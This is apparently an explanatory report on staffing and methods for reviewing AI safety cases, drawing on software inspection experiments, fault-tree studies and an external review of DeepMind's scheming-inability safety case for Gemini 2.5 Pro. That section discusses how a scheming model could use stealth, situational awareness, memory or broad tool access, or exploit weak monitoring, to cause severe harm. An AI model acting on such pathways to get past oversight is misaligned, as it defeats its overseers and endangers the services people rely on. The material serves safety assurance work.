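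One of the more flexible methods that Briand and colleagues tested overestimated the number of defects by as much as 307% with only two inspectors. They concluded that no method was fully satisfactory for small groups. Chun (2006), in *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model*, accounts for inspectors' tendency to find the same errors and reports better results than methods that assume independence. This approach requires enough inspectors, or enough past reviews, to measure that tendency.

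The two-reviewer formula can also overestimate the number of flaws. In the invented example from the discussion of shared misses, one reviewer is good at finding false statements and the other at finding missing assumptions. If a safety case has 100 flaws, half of each type, each reviewer finds 50 but they have only 16 in common, so the formula gives 156. If Ana and Ben read different chapters, their lists won't overlap at all and the formula gives no answer. A small overlap can therefore mean that many flaws remain, or only that the reviewers found different kinds of flaws or read different chapters.

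When reviewers use similar methods on the same text, the estimate of remaining flaws is best treated as a probable minimum. An estimate of zero may simply mean that the reviewers share a blind spot. The estimate is also valid only if Ben worked without seeing Ana's list, since copying increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate too low.

### When to stop adding reviewers

Another review is worth having if

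expected number of new flaws × expected harm from leaving one in place > cost of the review

Review takes the developer's time as well as the reviewer's. Of the problems that Porter's reviewers wrote down before their meetings, only 13% were true defects. The rest were false alarms or matters of style and maintenance, so someone had to deal with nearly seven other comments for each true defect.

The reviewers' lists give a rough idea of how many new flaws another reviewer would find. The number of real flaws that only one reviewer found, divided by the number of reviewers, is how many the last reviewer added, averaged over every order in which they could have worked. In the example, Ana alone found six flaws and Ben alone found four, so the second reviewer added five on average. A third reviewer of the same kind should add fewer, because the easier flaws have already been found. The overlap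 estimate suggests that four flaws remain and that a reviewer finds a little over half of them, so the third reviewer should add about two.

It makes sense to estimate separately how many serious flaws another reviewer would find, because expecting a third reviewer to find five awkward sentences is not a good reason to hire her.

Nielsen and Landauer did a similar calculation for a medium-large software project. They assumed 41 usability problems, a fixed cost of $4,000, $600 for each evaluator and a benefit of $15,000 for each problem found. The ratio of benefit to cost was highest at about four evaluators, but each evaluator up to the sixteenth still added more benefit than cost. Stopping at four because the ratio is highest there would mean giving up a large net gain, since the fifth evaluator would find nearly three new problems, worth about $43,000, for $600.

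Their better reason for using only about five evaluators at a time was that developers fix the problems the first evaluators find, and those changes can introduce new ones. It is therefore often wiser to save some evaluators for the next version. The same is true of a safety case that the developer expects to rewrite after review.

Missing a flaw in an AI model could do far more harm than missing a confusing menu. Suppose a safety case contains 20 flaws, each review costs $100,000, and reviews follow one of the three curves from the railway experiment. If a missed flaw adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a billion-dollar incident, its expected harm is $100,000. The table shows how many reviews are worth their cost at that level of harm and at two higher ones.

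| Expected harm from one missed flaw | Equally hard flaws | 22% of flaws invisible | Difficulty rises gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| $1 million | 10 | 8 | 14 |
| $10 million | 16 | 11 | 47 |

When the expected harm is about equal to the cost of a review, four or five reviews are enough on any of the curves, so the developer doesn't need to know much about the hardest flaws. When the harm is a hundred times greater, the number of reviews needed could be 11 or 47. It depends almost entirely on the flaws that the first nine teams missed, where the evidence is weakest.

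Few developers could find 47 qualified reviewers, and there would be little point in trying. The calculation assumes that each new reviewer resembles the earlier ones, and the tenth such reviewer adds only about 1% of the flaws on one fitted curve and far less on the other. A reviewer who searches differently could find many more new flaws for the same price, so the developer should look for one well before the tenth review.

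## Why missing hazards and assumptions escape review

Reviewers who work from the developer's document tend to search in much the same way because they follow its structure. The structure helps them check what is there, because each claim comes with its evidence. Ben knows which records to open and when he has finished. But an omission, such as the unread configuration files, has no row in the table, so nothing in the document prompts him to look for it. He might have edited a configuration file himself that morning and still not think of it while reading about code.

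### A car that won't start

The psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this kind of oversight in *Fault Trees*, using a fault tree for a car that fails to start. A fault tree is a diagram that begins with a failure and branches into its possible causes.

One group of college students saw the full tree, which had branches for the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a category called "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. Everyone estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged in each category. In the instructions, the researchers warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

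*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports how students used a fault tree to divide up the reasons a car fails to start. Students who saw the full tree put 39% of failures in the starting, ignition and mischief branches and 7.8% in "all other problems". Other students saw the tree without those three branches, and if they had noticed the gaps, they should have put 46.8% in "all other problems". They put only about twice the original 7.8% there and gave roughly four-fifths of the missing 39% to the battery, fuel and engine branches.

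A second experiment produced the same result. People in it who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. If readers of safety cases behave the same way, a developer who leaves out half the hazards will seem to have a safer system than one who lists them all.

The researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. The mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students had been.

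### Why people overlooked the branches

Later psychologists questioned whether the participants had really forgotten anything. Edward Hirt and John Castellan argued in 1988 that people may redefine the categories they are given. Someone who sees no ignition branch might put an ignition fault under "battery", since both are electrical. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate three explanations:

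- Availability: causes that are not on the page don't come to mind.
- Ambiguity: people count the missing causes under the branches that remain.
- Credibility: people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the main causes, so they infer that anything missing must be rare.

Ambiguity about where a hazard belongs is fairly harmless in a review, because a reviewer who puts a hazard under the wrong heading has at least thought of it. Credibility is more serious. It was reasonable for a student to trust a researcher's diagram, but a reviewer who trusts the developer's list of hazards has given up an important part of the job. Availability would be a problem even for a suspicious reviewer, because she can doubt the developer's honesty and still think only of the hazards on the list.

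The result for mechanics also needs qualifying, because expertise seems to reduce the problem without removing it. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

Reviewers of safety cases may be more likely than these participants to notice omissions for one reason, and less likely for another. Nobody asked the students or mechanics to look for missing branches. They were dividing up percentages, and they might have done much better if asked what was missing. However, drivers know that cars have ignition systems. A reviewer of an AI model may overlook a hazard she knows about, but she may also never have heard of it, in which case asking her what is missing won't help.

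### What readers found in real safety arguments

*A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by William Greenwell, John Knight, Michael Holloway and Jacob Pease, also provides some evidence from a reading of three real safety arguments. Two concerned European air traffic management and one concerned a proposed Swiss repository for radioactive waste. Knight also worked on the experiment with 27 versions of a program.

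They found fallacies in these professional documents and sorted such fallacies into categories for reviewers with no training in logic. One category is omitting key evidence. Another common mistake is arguing that a whole system is safe because each of its parts is. The invented developer made a similar mistake with its two claims about engineers.

The readers did not always agree about which passages were fallacious. Some may have missed flaws that others saw, or they may have disagreed about what counts as a flaw. Nobody had planted the flaws, so there was no list of known flaws to check the readers' findings against. Omissions are especially open to dispute because readers can differ about what an argument needs. The study shows that fallacies can get into serious safety arguments, but with three arguments and a handful of readers, it can't show how often reviewers miss them.

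### Separate teams at a chemical plant

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre helped to run two exercises in which each team made its own list of what could go wrong at a plant, without an author's structure to influence it. In the first, which began in 1988, eleven teams separately analysed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant. In the second, a project called ASSURANCE that reported in 2002, seven teams did the same for another ammonia store.

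The teams in ASSURANCE listed different hazards and gave widely different estimates of how often the same accident would happen. Some of the disagreement came from method. Teams that ranked accidents by probability could reach completely different conclusions from teams that considered only how bad the consequences would be. The teams that used probabilities agreed fairly well on the ranking, even though their frequency estimates were far apart.

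Industry has stored ammonia for generations, and these were professional risk analysts. If their lists of hazards didn't match, it would be surprising if one AI developer's list were complete. A reviewer's list will also be incomplete, so a difference between the two doesn't necessarily mean the developer made a mistake. The useful result is the two lists combined.

### The outside review of DeepMind's safety case

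*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes the most detailed AI example, a review of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the developer did not intend. DeepMind first argues that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and how people are using it. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities.

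The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months. They had experience in safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though for some it was their first work on safety cases. Each began by reading DeepMind's paper alone and writing down doubts. The team then analysed the paper in several ways, trying to show that the system was not safe.

These are some of the main omissions, arranged by the step in which the team worked them out:

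| Step | What the reviewers found missing |
|---|---|
| Comparing the scope with what other industries expect | A definition of severe harm; whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or all of Google; what would make the case expire |
| Building a model of the system | Memory, tools, permissions, monitors and the people in charge |
| Tracing risk pathways | Routes to severe harm that need neither stealth nor situational awareness |
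| Checking the logic and the cited sources | Evidence that ordinary human oversight is as effective as the argument requires |
| Weighing the test results | Variety: nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness are versions of one task |
| Writing counter-cases | An argument that tests of behaviour are enough; evidence about how the company controls updates and governs safety |

The system model is probably the clearest example of a step that exposes omissions. The reviewers drew a diagram with eleven components, including the software that assembles the model's instructions, its memory and the tools through which it acts. DeepMind's tests covered only one of these, the language model. But the other components can supply what the model lacks. A model that understands little about its surroundings may read about them in its instructions or in notes from an earlier session. It may also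 need less stealth if it can reach a harmful result through a series of steps that each look innocent.

In one of the risk pathways, an engineer gives a coding assistant access to live systems, and the assistant changes both the code and the service's configuration. A colleague approves the changes without seeing the danger, and a normal rise in traffic sets off a widespread outage. The model can cause this harm without stealth or situational awareness because people gave it access and approved its changes. The invented developer missed a very similar risk by forgetting the configuration files.

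The top claim in DeepMind's diagram is that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, and it does not mention scheming. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had chosen the broad wording deliberately, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model schemed. A pathway in which oversight fails is therefore a proper objection to the claim as written, even though DeepMind could fairly reply that its paper is about scheming and that this pathway is an accident. DeepMind can respond by narrowing the claim or extending the argument.

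The reviewers also looked for real events that contradicted DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in damage. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a mistaken software release.

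CrowdStrike is a good counterexample. Knight Capital is weaker, because its loss was well below the $1 billion threshold for severe harm that the reviewers had adopted. Both were also accidents, whereas a model trying to cause such an outage would need some stealth to make its update look acceptable, though hardly as much as the most skilled humans have.

### Counter-cases

A counter-case is a structured argument, with its own claims and evidence, that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. It doesn't have to prove that harm will happen. The DeepMind reviewers brainstormed several and developed three, which challenged DeepMind's reliance on tests, its reliance on human oversight, and the lack of evidence about the company itself.

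Counter-cases can expose omissions because their writers have to start from a different conclusion. If Ana must argue that the invented model could cause a billion-dollar outage even though engineers read all its code, she has to find a way for the model to reach the live services without code. This will soon lead her to ask what the model can edit besides code.

In the third DeepMind counter-case, the reviewers in effect asked how a deployment could go wrong even if every test result were correct. One answer was that developers keep updating their models, so results for one version may not apply to the next. Another was that commercial pressure might lead the company to relax the oversight the argument depends on. A reader who checked only the test results would have had little reason to raise either point.

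This method also produces objections that no developer could answer by revising the document. The first counter-case argues that systems capable of severe harm usually need a failure probability of around one in a billion, which testing from the outside cannot establish. The reviewers are right about this, because 95% confidence in such a low rate would require about three billion independent tests without a failure. But the same objection applies to any AI safety case that rests on tests of behaviour, so it is a reason to ask for other kinds of evidence and doesn't show that DeepMind overlooked anything in particular.

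### How much was new

The reviewers checked DeepMind's logic and listed 20 defeaters, ten of which they marked as points DeepMind had already raised. For instance, DeepMind had admitted that its human baselines were few and noisy, and that AI agents might face weaker oversight than people do.

Five of the other ten concern what the rest of the system can supply to the model, such as information in its instructions, stored memories or overly broad access to tools. DeepMind's staff had been open about weaknesses in the parts of the argument they wrote. The outsiders added most where DeepMind had written little, as one would expect if authors and readers both tend to stay within the document's structure. This is only one list, though, and the counts depend on how finely the reviewers divided their points.

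Some of these omissions may exist only in the published paper. DeepMind may have a system model and a record of hazards that it didn't publish, and the reviewers acknowledge that they would not have seen them. Their only contact with DeepMind was when the company clarified the top claim at the start and when it was invited to comment on a draft near the end. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had written it as research, so they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. Some of the gaps would be serious in a release document but normal in a research paper.

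### What the first reading caught and the later work lost

The team's solo readings were surprisingly productive. The reviewers' first notes already contained many of the concerns they later developed in detail. They had some guidance, having studied the review method the week before, but had not yet built any models or counter-cases. The table above therefore shows where the team worked out each omission, which may not be where someone first noticed it.

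Reviewers with more experience of AI, model testing and safety engineering noticed more at this stage. The early concerns also became evident mainly when the team combined everyone's notes, so a single reader could easily have missed many of them. The team gives no figures for either observation, and a pattern among six people may be due to just one or two of them. A count of who noticed what would have shown whether two readers would have been enough.

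At the end of the project the team went back to the first notes and found several significant doubts that nobody had followed up:

- DeepMind's case concerns whether the model is able to scheme, not whether it is inclined to.
- It treats the ability as something a model either has or lacks, when a model might have it in part.
- A model doesn't need stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.
- It is unclear whether DeepMind is arguing that the model is incapable of severe harm or that its overseers would prevent it.

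The last of these is central to the argument, because tests of ability support the first conclusion and evidence about monitoring supports the second. The team says it might have developed these points with more time. Lack of time is probably not the whole explanation, since the team spent some of it on an evidence-weighing exercise whose results it says were not directly useful. When reviewers split into separate lines of work, no one is responsible for a doubt that fits none of them.

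One easy remedy is to number every doubt from the first reading, assign each to a named person and check the list halfway through the review. Each doubt should get a short written answer, even if the answer is that the doubt doesn't matter.

The review was a demonstration with one team, one safety case and no comparison group, so it doesn't show what six people would have found by simply reading carefully for the same number of days. Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the paper, also helped create Assurance 2.0, the method the team used, so the paper's favourable verdict on the method is not disinterested. Experiments on reading techniques offer better comparisons, although they used other kinds of document.

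### Listing hazards before reading the developer's list

The DeepMind reviewers recommend that outsiders do their own analysis of risk pathways and compare it with the developer's. They also recommend that people work alone before discussing their ideas, so that neither the developer nor a confident colleague sets the agenda. For the invented safety case, the procedure could go like this:

1. The developer sends Ana a description of the system, its users and its permissions, but not the safety case.
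2. Ana lists the ways it could cause severe harm and the assumptions that would have to hold to prevent each one. Ben does the same separately.
3. They combine their lists, keeping every item.
4. They read the safety case and match its hazards and assumptions against their own.
5. The developer answers each unmatched item by pointing to where the case deals with it, giving a reason to exclude it, or changing the case.

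Ana can now find the configuration files by reading down her list of permissions. The omission appears there as an unmatched item, which is much easier to see than a gap in an argument about code.

The developer also writes the description in the first step and may forget the configuration files there too. It is safer to give Ana the permission records from the live system and let her question an engineer who works on it.

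Hazards that appear only on the developer's list show what the reviewers tend to miss. Because the reviewers made their list without seeing the developer's, the overlap also gives a rough capture-recapture estimate of how many hazards are on neither list.

Assumptions are harder to list than hazards because people rarely notice that they are making them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, suggests one way to look for them. It works through the decision of a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent. The researchers thought that one of the most valuable additions to ordinary practice was to search the argument for simplifications and judge whether each is true enough for the decision. Such a search might turn up, for example, the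 simplification that the model affects live services only through code. The researchers used role-based analysis of this scenario and did not study a real company's decision, so the method's success rate in practice is unknown.

No one has tested the full procedure on an AI safety case. The DeepMind reviewers didn't follow it, since all six read DeepMind's paper before they brainstormed their own risk pathways. They still found routes to harm outside DeepMind's argument, but the fault-tree experiments suggest that they might have thought of more if they had listed pathways before reading the paper.

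### Does it cost too much?

One objection is that outsiders who list hazards freely will take a long time and raise many irrelevant worries. The DeepMind review gives this some support. It took about four person-months, and its appendices include mass surveillance by Google and badly calibrated robots, which have little to do with whether Gemini can scheme.

But most of that time went on work other than making lists. Six people working one day a week for three months spend about 78 days in total. If each had spent one day listing hazards before opening DeepMind's paper, the review would have taken six more days, or about 8% longer. Listing first can also save time. The reviewers note that, with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early, asked for the missing system model and risk pathways, and waited for those before doing the detailed work.

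The cost of irrelevant concerns is also easy to exaggerate. Suppose the six days cost $9,000 and produce 20 hazards that the developer's list lacks. Spending an hour on each at $200 an hour brings the total to $13,000. Suppose also that a serious missing hazard carries an expected harm of $100,000, as in the earlier example of a one-in-10,000 chance of a billion-dollar incident. The exercise is then worth its cost if it has at least a 13% chance of finding one such hazard that the developer can remove, even if the other 19 hazards are irrelevant.

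The objection is stronger when the same few engineers have to answer every concern in the week before a release. Reviewers can reduce the burden by stating, for each hazard, how the model would get from its actual permissions to severe harm, and which claim in the safety case would then be false. In a safety case about scheming, the concern about mass surveillance would probably fail this test, while the one about configuration files would pass easily. The test should wait until people have finished writing their lists, because otherwise they may drop a vague worry that a colleague could have made precise.

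Listing takes a day and a full review takes months, so a developer could pay for one or two full reviews and ask several other people, such as a security engineer, someone who runs the live services and a specialist in industrial accidents, to spend a day each on listing. The chemical plant exercises suggest that their lists would differ. Language models can add suggestions at very little cost. None of this would reveal a hazard that nobody involved knows enough to imagine, but any engineer who worked on the live services could have named the configuration files if someone had asked her before showing her an argument about code.

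## Which mix of people and methods finds more

A security engineer and a person who runs the live services would probably list different hazards, but they differ in several ways at once. A developer choosing reviewers needs to know which of these differences matter, because some are much cheaper to arrange than others. Ana and Ben could differ in four ways:

- Method: Ana checks each claim against its evidence, while Ben draws a diagram of the system and traces routes to harm.
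- Subject knowledge: Ana knows how tests of AI models go wrong, and Ben knows how large online services fail.
- Professional background: Ana has a degree in computer science, and Ben trained as a chemical engineer.
- Information: Ana has the test logs, while Ben has the permission records and an hour with an engineer.

Developers have a reason to mix different kinds of reviewers if those reviewers miss different flaws. If one kind of reviewer is better at finding every type of flaw, the developer should hire two of that kind.

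### Two techniques for reading a specification

Li, Li and Huang (2025), in *Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity*, tested mixed methods and mixed backgrounds in the same experiment. The researchers, from Tsinghua University, recruited 23 undergraduates at Ohio State University to look for defects in software specifications for systems such as a reactor protection system and an elevator. Nobody had planted the defects. Each student also received a document stating what the system's users needed, and any mismatch between that document and the specification counted as a defect.

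Every student learned two techniques for reading a specification. The first was a checklist of yes-or-no questions. For the second, the student turned the specification into a model of the system's states, and a software tool ran the model through a set of scenarios. The student then searched the output for wrong behaviour and traced it back to the specification.

After practising both techniques, the students inspected two small specifications of three pages each, two medium ones of six pages each and two large ones of 11 and 12 pages. For each size, about half used the checklist on one document and the modelling technique on the other, and the rest did the reverse.

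The students always worked alone. Li and colleagues created teams afterwards by combining individual students' lists in every possible way, and counted a defect as missed if no member of the team had found it. These are the average shares of defects that teams missed:

| Team | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, both using the checklist | 15% | 50% | 53% |
| Two, both modelling | 4.7% | 26% | 29% |
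| Two, one using each | 2.7% | 22% | 25% |
| Four, all using the checklist | 5% | 32% | 37% |
| Four, all modelling | 0.2% | 15% | 14% |
| Four, two using each | 0.1% | 4% | 7% |

Mixed teams did best at every team size, even though modelling alone worked much better than checklists alone. The advantage is given as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread among teams. Values around 0.2 are small and values above 0.8 are large. Mixed pairs had an advantage of 1.10 to 1.31 over checklist pairs, but only 0.21 to 0.32 over modelling pairs. A developer whose two reviewers both use a weak checklist would therefore gain more by switching both to a better method than by mixing methods afterwards.

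Mixing mattered more in teams of four. A mixed team's advantage over four modellers was 0.24 on small documents, where almost nothing was left to find, but 1.20 on medium documents and 0.70 on large ones.

These results also agree with the two-method calculation for shared misses. On medium documents, the average student missed 44% of defects when modelling and 66% with the checklist. If misses were independent, a mixed pair would have missed 29% of defects and two modellers 19%. Mixed pairs missed 22%, and pairs of modellers missed 26%. On small and large documents too, students shared more misses than chance would predict when they used the same technique, and fewer when they used different ones.

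Li and colleagues found that students caught more missing and superfluous items by modelling, and more incorrect statements with the checklist. This supports having at least one reviewer build something from the document, since it is hard to build a working model without noticing gaps. But the students could also find omissions by comparing the specification with the statement of users' needs. A reviewer of an AI safety case has no second document that lists every hazard, so modelling would probably find a smaller share of the omissions in a safety case.

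### How far to trust the combined teams

The statistical tests overstate how certain the advantage over modelling pairs is, because they treat the mixed teams as separate observations. For the small documents, all 7,260 mixed teams of four reuse the lists of the same 23 students. But the advantage is in the same direction for all three sizes of document.

Combining lists also leaves out anything a team might discover or lose by talking. Li and colleagues justify this with earlier research in which meetings had little effect on the total, but in the Lucent code inspections, 30% of the defects first came up in a meeting.

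The students were also beginners, with two days of training and practice before the tests. The small specifications had only five or six known defects each, and the researchers relied on capture-recapture estimates for the totals, which may leave out defects that are very hard to find. Boyuan Li, the first author, had helped invent the modelling technique, although the colleague who ran the sessions did not know the hypotheses.

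Biffl and Halling (2003), in *Investigating the defect detection effectiveness and cost benefit of nominal inspection teams*, reached a similar conclusion from other data. Combining reading techniques was considerably more effective than using only the best one, and above a certain team size, choosing the right mix mattered more than adding an inspector. But they also studied teams whose members didn't communicate, and used a probabilistic model for part of the analysis, so their work doesn't show how well mixed teams do when people work together.

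### Giving each reviewer a different job

Adam Porter, who also worked on the Lucent inspections, and two colleagues tested whether reviewers do better when each has a separate job (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995, *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*). They had 16 teams of three graduate students each inspect two specifications, one for a system that monitors water levels and one for a car's cruise control.

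Some teams searched however they liked, and in others every member used the same checklist. In the remaining teams, each member followed a different "scenario", a step-by-step procedure for finding one class of fault. The three scenarios covered inconsistent data, incorrect functions, and missing or ambiguous functions.

Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent. In both groups, the scenario teams found more:

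| Participants | Without scenarios | With scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 35% of faults | 51% of faults |
| Professionals | 21% of faults | 38% of faults |

The professionals' result comes from only four inspections with each method. Their checklist teams did particularly badly, finding about 16% of the faults, while teams with no set procedure found 26%.

In the student experiment, reviewers with scenarios found more of the faults their scenarios targeted and no fewer of the others. Having a narrow job therefore didn't seem to make them overlook other faults, even though the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist did. The result also gives some support for making one reviewer responsible for omissions, but the relevant scenario covered ambiguities too, and no scenario covered missing performance requirements, missing interfaces or missing details of the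 operating environment.

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the advantage. Regnell, Runeson and Thelin (2000), in *Are the perspectives really different?*, summarise three more experiments with the same two specifications:

| Replication | Students | Did scenarios help? |
|---|---|---|
| Bari, Italy | 30 | No, even for the faults they targeted |
| Linköping, Sweden | 24 | No |
| Strathclyde, Scotland | 50 | Yes for cruise control, no for water levels |

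A later analysis pooled all five experiments and found that scenarios worked better overall, but the size of the effect varied widely. *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) reports that the researchers in Bari and Linköping thought their students knew too little about the subject and had to learn too many new things at once. That is plausible, but people tend to look for explanations like this after a disappointing result.

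We can't tell even from the successful experiments whether the benefit came from differences between the reviewers, because none included a team whose three members all used the same scenario. The scenario teams may have done better simply because a careful procedure works better than a vague checklist.

### Reading as a user, a designer or a tester

In perspective-based reading, each reviewer takes the role of someone who will use the document. A reviewer acting as a tester might write test cases from it, while one acting as a user works out how people would operate the system.

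The method has done well against less structured reading. In an experiment by Laitenberger and colleagues, 18 practitioners inspected software design diagrams. Teams using perspectives found 58% of the defects, about 41% more than checklist teams, and spent 58% less time per defect. *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) compared the methods among 60 software developers at Bosch Telecom, who inspected code in pairs. The perspective pairs again found more defects, with less effort per defect.

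Regnell and colleagues tested whether reviewers reading from different perspectives find different defects. They assigned 30 students at Lund University to read as users, designers or testers, ten to each role. Half of each group inspected a cash machine specification with 29 known defects, and the other half inspected a parking garage specification with 30. They found no significant difference in which defects the three groups found.

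Their published counts make it possible to calculate what teams of three would have found on average:

| Specification | One reader from each perspective | Three readers from one perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Cash machine | 14.9 of 29 | 14.4 of 29 |
| Parking garage | 14.3 of 30 | 14.3 of 30 |

The right-hand column shows the average across the three perspectives. Mixing the perspectives raised the number of defects found by 0.5 in one document and did not raise it in the other. In another student experiment, at Kaiserslautern, reviewers using different perspectives also did not differ significantly in the classes of defect they found.

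There is some evidence on the other side. In a NASA experiment that Regnell and colleagues describe, individual professionals reading NASA's own documents did not do significantly better with perspectives, but simulated teams did, as one would expect if reviewers with different perspectives found different defects. Laitenberger and colleagues also say the method succeeds because it directs reviewers to different subsets of defects.

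Much of the benefit of perspective-based reading probably comes from making reviewers work actively with the text, and the perspectives probably differ less than their names suggest. The two techniques at Ohio State differed far more, because Li and colleagues chose them to have as little in common as possible. A developer will probably gain little from telling Ana to "think like an attacker" and Ben to "think like a regulator" if both read the same pages in the same way.

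More detailed instructions don't necessarily help either. In Trondheim, 48 students each used the original perspective instructions or a fuller version. Those with the fuller version took longer and reported fewer possible defects, and their detection rate was no higher.

### What reviewers know and what they studied

Subject knowledge affects how many problems people find, as the study of the telephone banking system showed. General experience is a less reliable predictor. In the NASA experiment, more experienced reviewers did not find more defects.

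Familiarity with cruise control may explain some of the conflicting results for scenarios. The two experiments that clearly favoured scenarios took place in the United States, where cruise control was more common than in Europe. A driver who has used it knows that braking should switch it off, and might notice if the specification doesn't mention this. Regnell and colleagues report this explanation from a meta-analysis, but it could not be tested with the available data.

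None of these studies mixed people with different subject knowledge and counted what the team missed. Still, we can reasonably expect subject knowledge to affect which hazards people miss. For example, two excellent model testers who don't know how a cloud service fails may overlook the same route to an outage.

The evidence on professional background is weaker and partly contradictory. The experiment by Li and colleagues included 11 computer science students and 10 electrical engineering students, and it compared pairs from the same major with pairs that had one student from each. Mixed pairs had no significant advantage in any of 12 comparisons, with either technique or any size of document. In 11 of the 12, they missed slightly more defects (Cohen's d between 0.03 and 0.27).

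This is weak evidence that background doesn't matter. The tests had only 5% to 18% statistical power, so they would usually miss differences as small as the ones observed. Li and colleagues say that low power in one of these comparisons shows a low chance of missing a real difference, but it means the chance is high. The students also had the same training, technique and documents, and two kinds of engineering student aren't very different. A developer can't infer much from this result about pairing a software engineer with a virologist.

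Carver, Nagappan and Page (2008), in *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections*, ran a larger experiment with more than 70 professionals at Microsoft. Inspectors with degrees unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than those with computer science degrees. Experience of writing requirements also helped, but degree level and other work experience made no significant difference.

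This experiment compared individuals, so it doesn't show that the two groups found different defects or that a mixed pair would have done better than two people from the better group. People who get a job at Microsoft without a computer science degree may also be unusually capable in other ways. But the result is a good reason not to reject a reviewer of an AI safety case just because she has never studied computer science.

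### What reviewers can see

Li and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, giving inspectors on the same team different information. For example, some could use the written statement of users' needs while others talk to the users directly. None of the other experiments described here varied information within a team.

There is still a strong argument for giving a reviewer additional records when the safety case leaves out a fact about the system. Suppose a reviewer who has only the invented developer's safety case has a 95% chance of missing the configuration files, while one who also has the permission records has a 30% chance. Two reviewers with only the safety case will both miss the files about 90% of the time. If one of them also has the records, the chance that both miss the files falls to about 29%.

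Giving both reviewers the records would be better still, reducing the figure to 9%. Withholding documents to make reviewers different is therefore usually a mistake. Variety is useful when it comes from sources that no single reviewer has time to use fully, such as interviews. For example, Ana can question the person who ran the tests while Ben questions the person who runs the live services.

### Can a varied team beat the ablest people?

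Many arguments for varied teams draw on a theorem by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), they showed that a randomly chosen group can do better than a group of the best individual performers.

They imagined a problem with many possible solutions, whose values everyone agrees on. A solver starts with one solution, improves it as far as she can and stops. A group works like a relay team. When one member can't improve the solution further, another takes over, and the group stops when nobody can improve it. The argument has four main premises:

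1. Solvers never replace a solution with a worse one.
2. No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
3. For every solution except the best, at least one type of solver can improve it.
4. One type of solver has a higher average score than any other.

Suppose someone draws an enormous pool of solvers from a fixed number of types. The pool will contain many copies of the best type, so all the top performers will be identical. They will get stuck in the same places, and by premise 2 they will sometimes get stuck before reaching the best solution. A large enough random group will almost certainly contain every type. By premise 3, someone in such a group can always make the next improvement, so the group always reaches the best solution.

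The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem has little mathematical content and mostly restates its own assumptions, and that people should not treat it as proof that diversity is better than ability in real groups. Her criticism is fair, because the "ablest" group in the theorem is one person copied several times, while the random group is large enough to include that person and everyone else.

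The premises also fit safety reviews badly. Premise 2 is certainly true of reviewers, and premise 4 is fairly harmless. But reviewers can make a safety case worse, for instance by persuading a developer to remove a correct warning, and they often disagree about whether a change is an improvement. Premise 3 is the most serious problem. It assumes somebody can find every remaining flaw, but nine teams of students all missed the same 22% of faults in the railway document. A developer hiring three people will also get neither three identical experts nor one of every type.

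The theorem does support the sensible point that a second reviewer adds nothing if she misses every flaw the best reviewer misses, but it gives no reason to prefer a weak reviewer because she is different.

### Staffing one safety case

Suppose the invented developer wants reviewers for its claim that the model cannot cause a billion-dollar incident. Four fields are relevant: safety engineering, model evaluation, the hazard itself (here, large service outages) and the developer's operations. As a simple illustration, suppose the safety case has equal numbers of flaws in each field, and that a reviewer finds 60% of the flaws in her own field and 20% of the others. If the reviewers miss any particular flaw independently, their average coverage is:

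| Reviewers | All from one field | From different fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 48% | 52% |
| 3 | 60% | 68% |
| 5 | 75% | 86% |

The team of five has two people from one field and one from each of the others. Mixing fields adds only 4 percentage points for a team of two, but 11 for a team of five.

A reviewer's ability can easily matter more than whether they come from a different field. Suppose a developer with one safety engineer adds a second, stronger one who finds 75% of the flaws in safety engineering and 35% of the others. Together they would find about 59%, compared with 52% for two ordinary reviewers from different fields. Developers should therefore consider what candidates have found in past reviews as well as their job titles.

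With these trade-offs in mind, a reasonable way to build the team would be:

| Reviewer | In teams of | Main method | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation specialist | Two, three and five | Checks each claim against its evidence | Raw test logs and approval records |
| Safety engineer | Two, three and five | Draws the system and traces routes to harm before reading the case | Permission records and an interview with an operations engineer |
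| Specialist in large outages | Three and five | Writes a counter-case | Records of past incidents |
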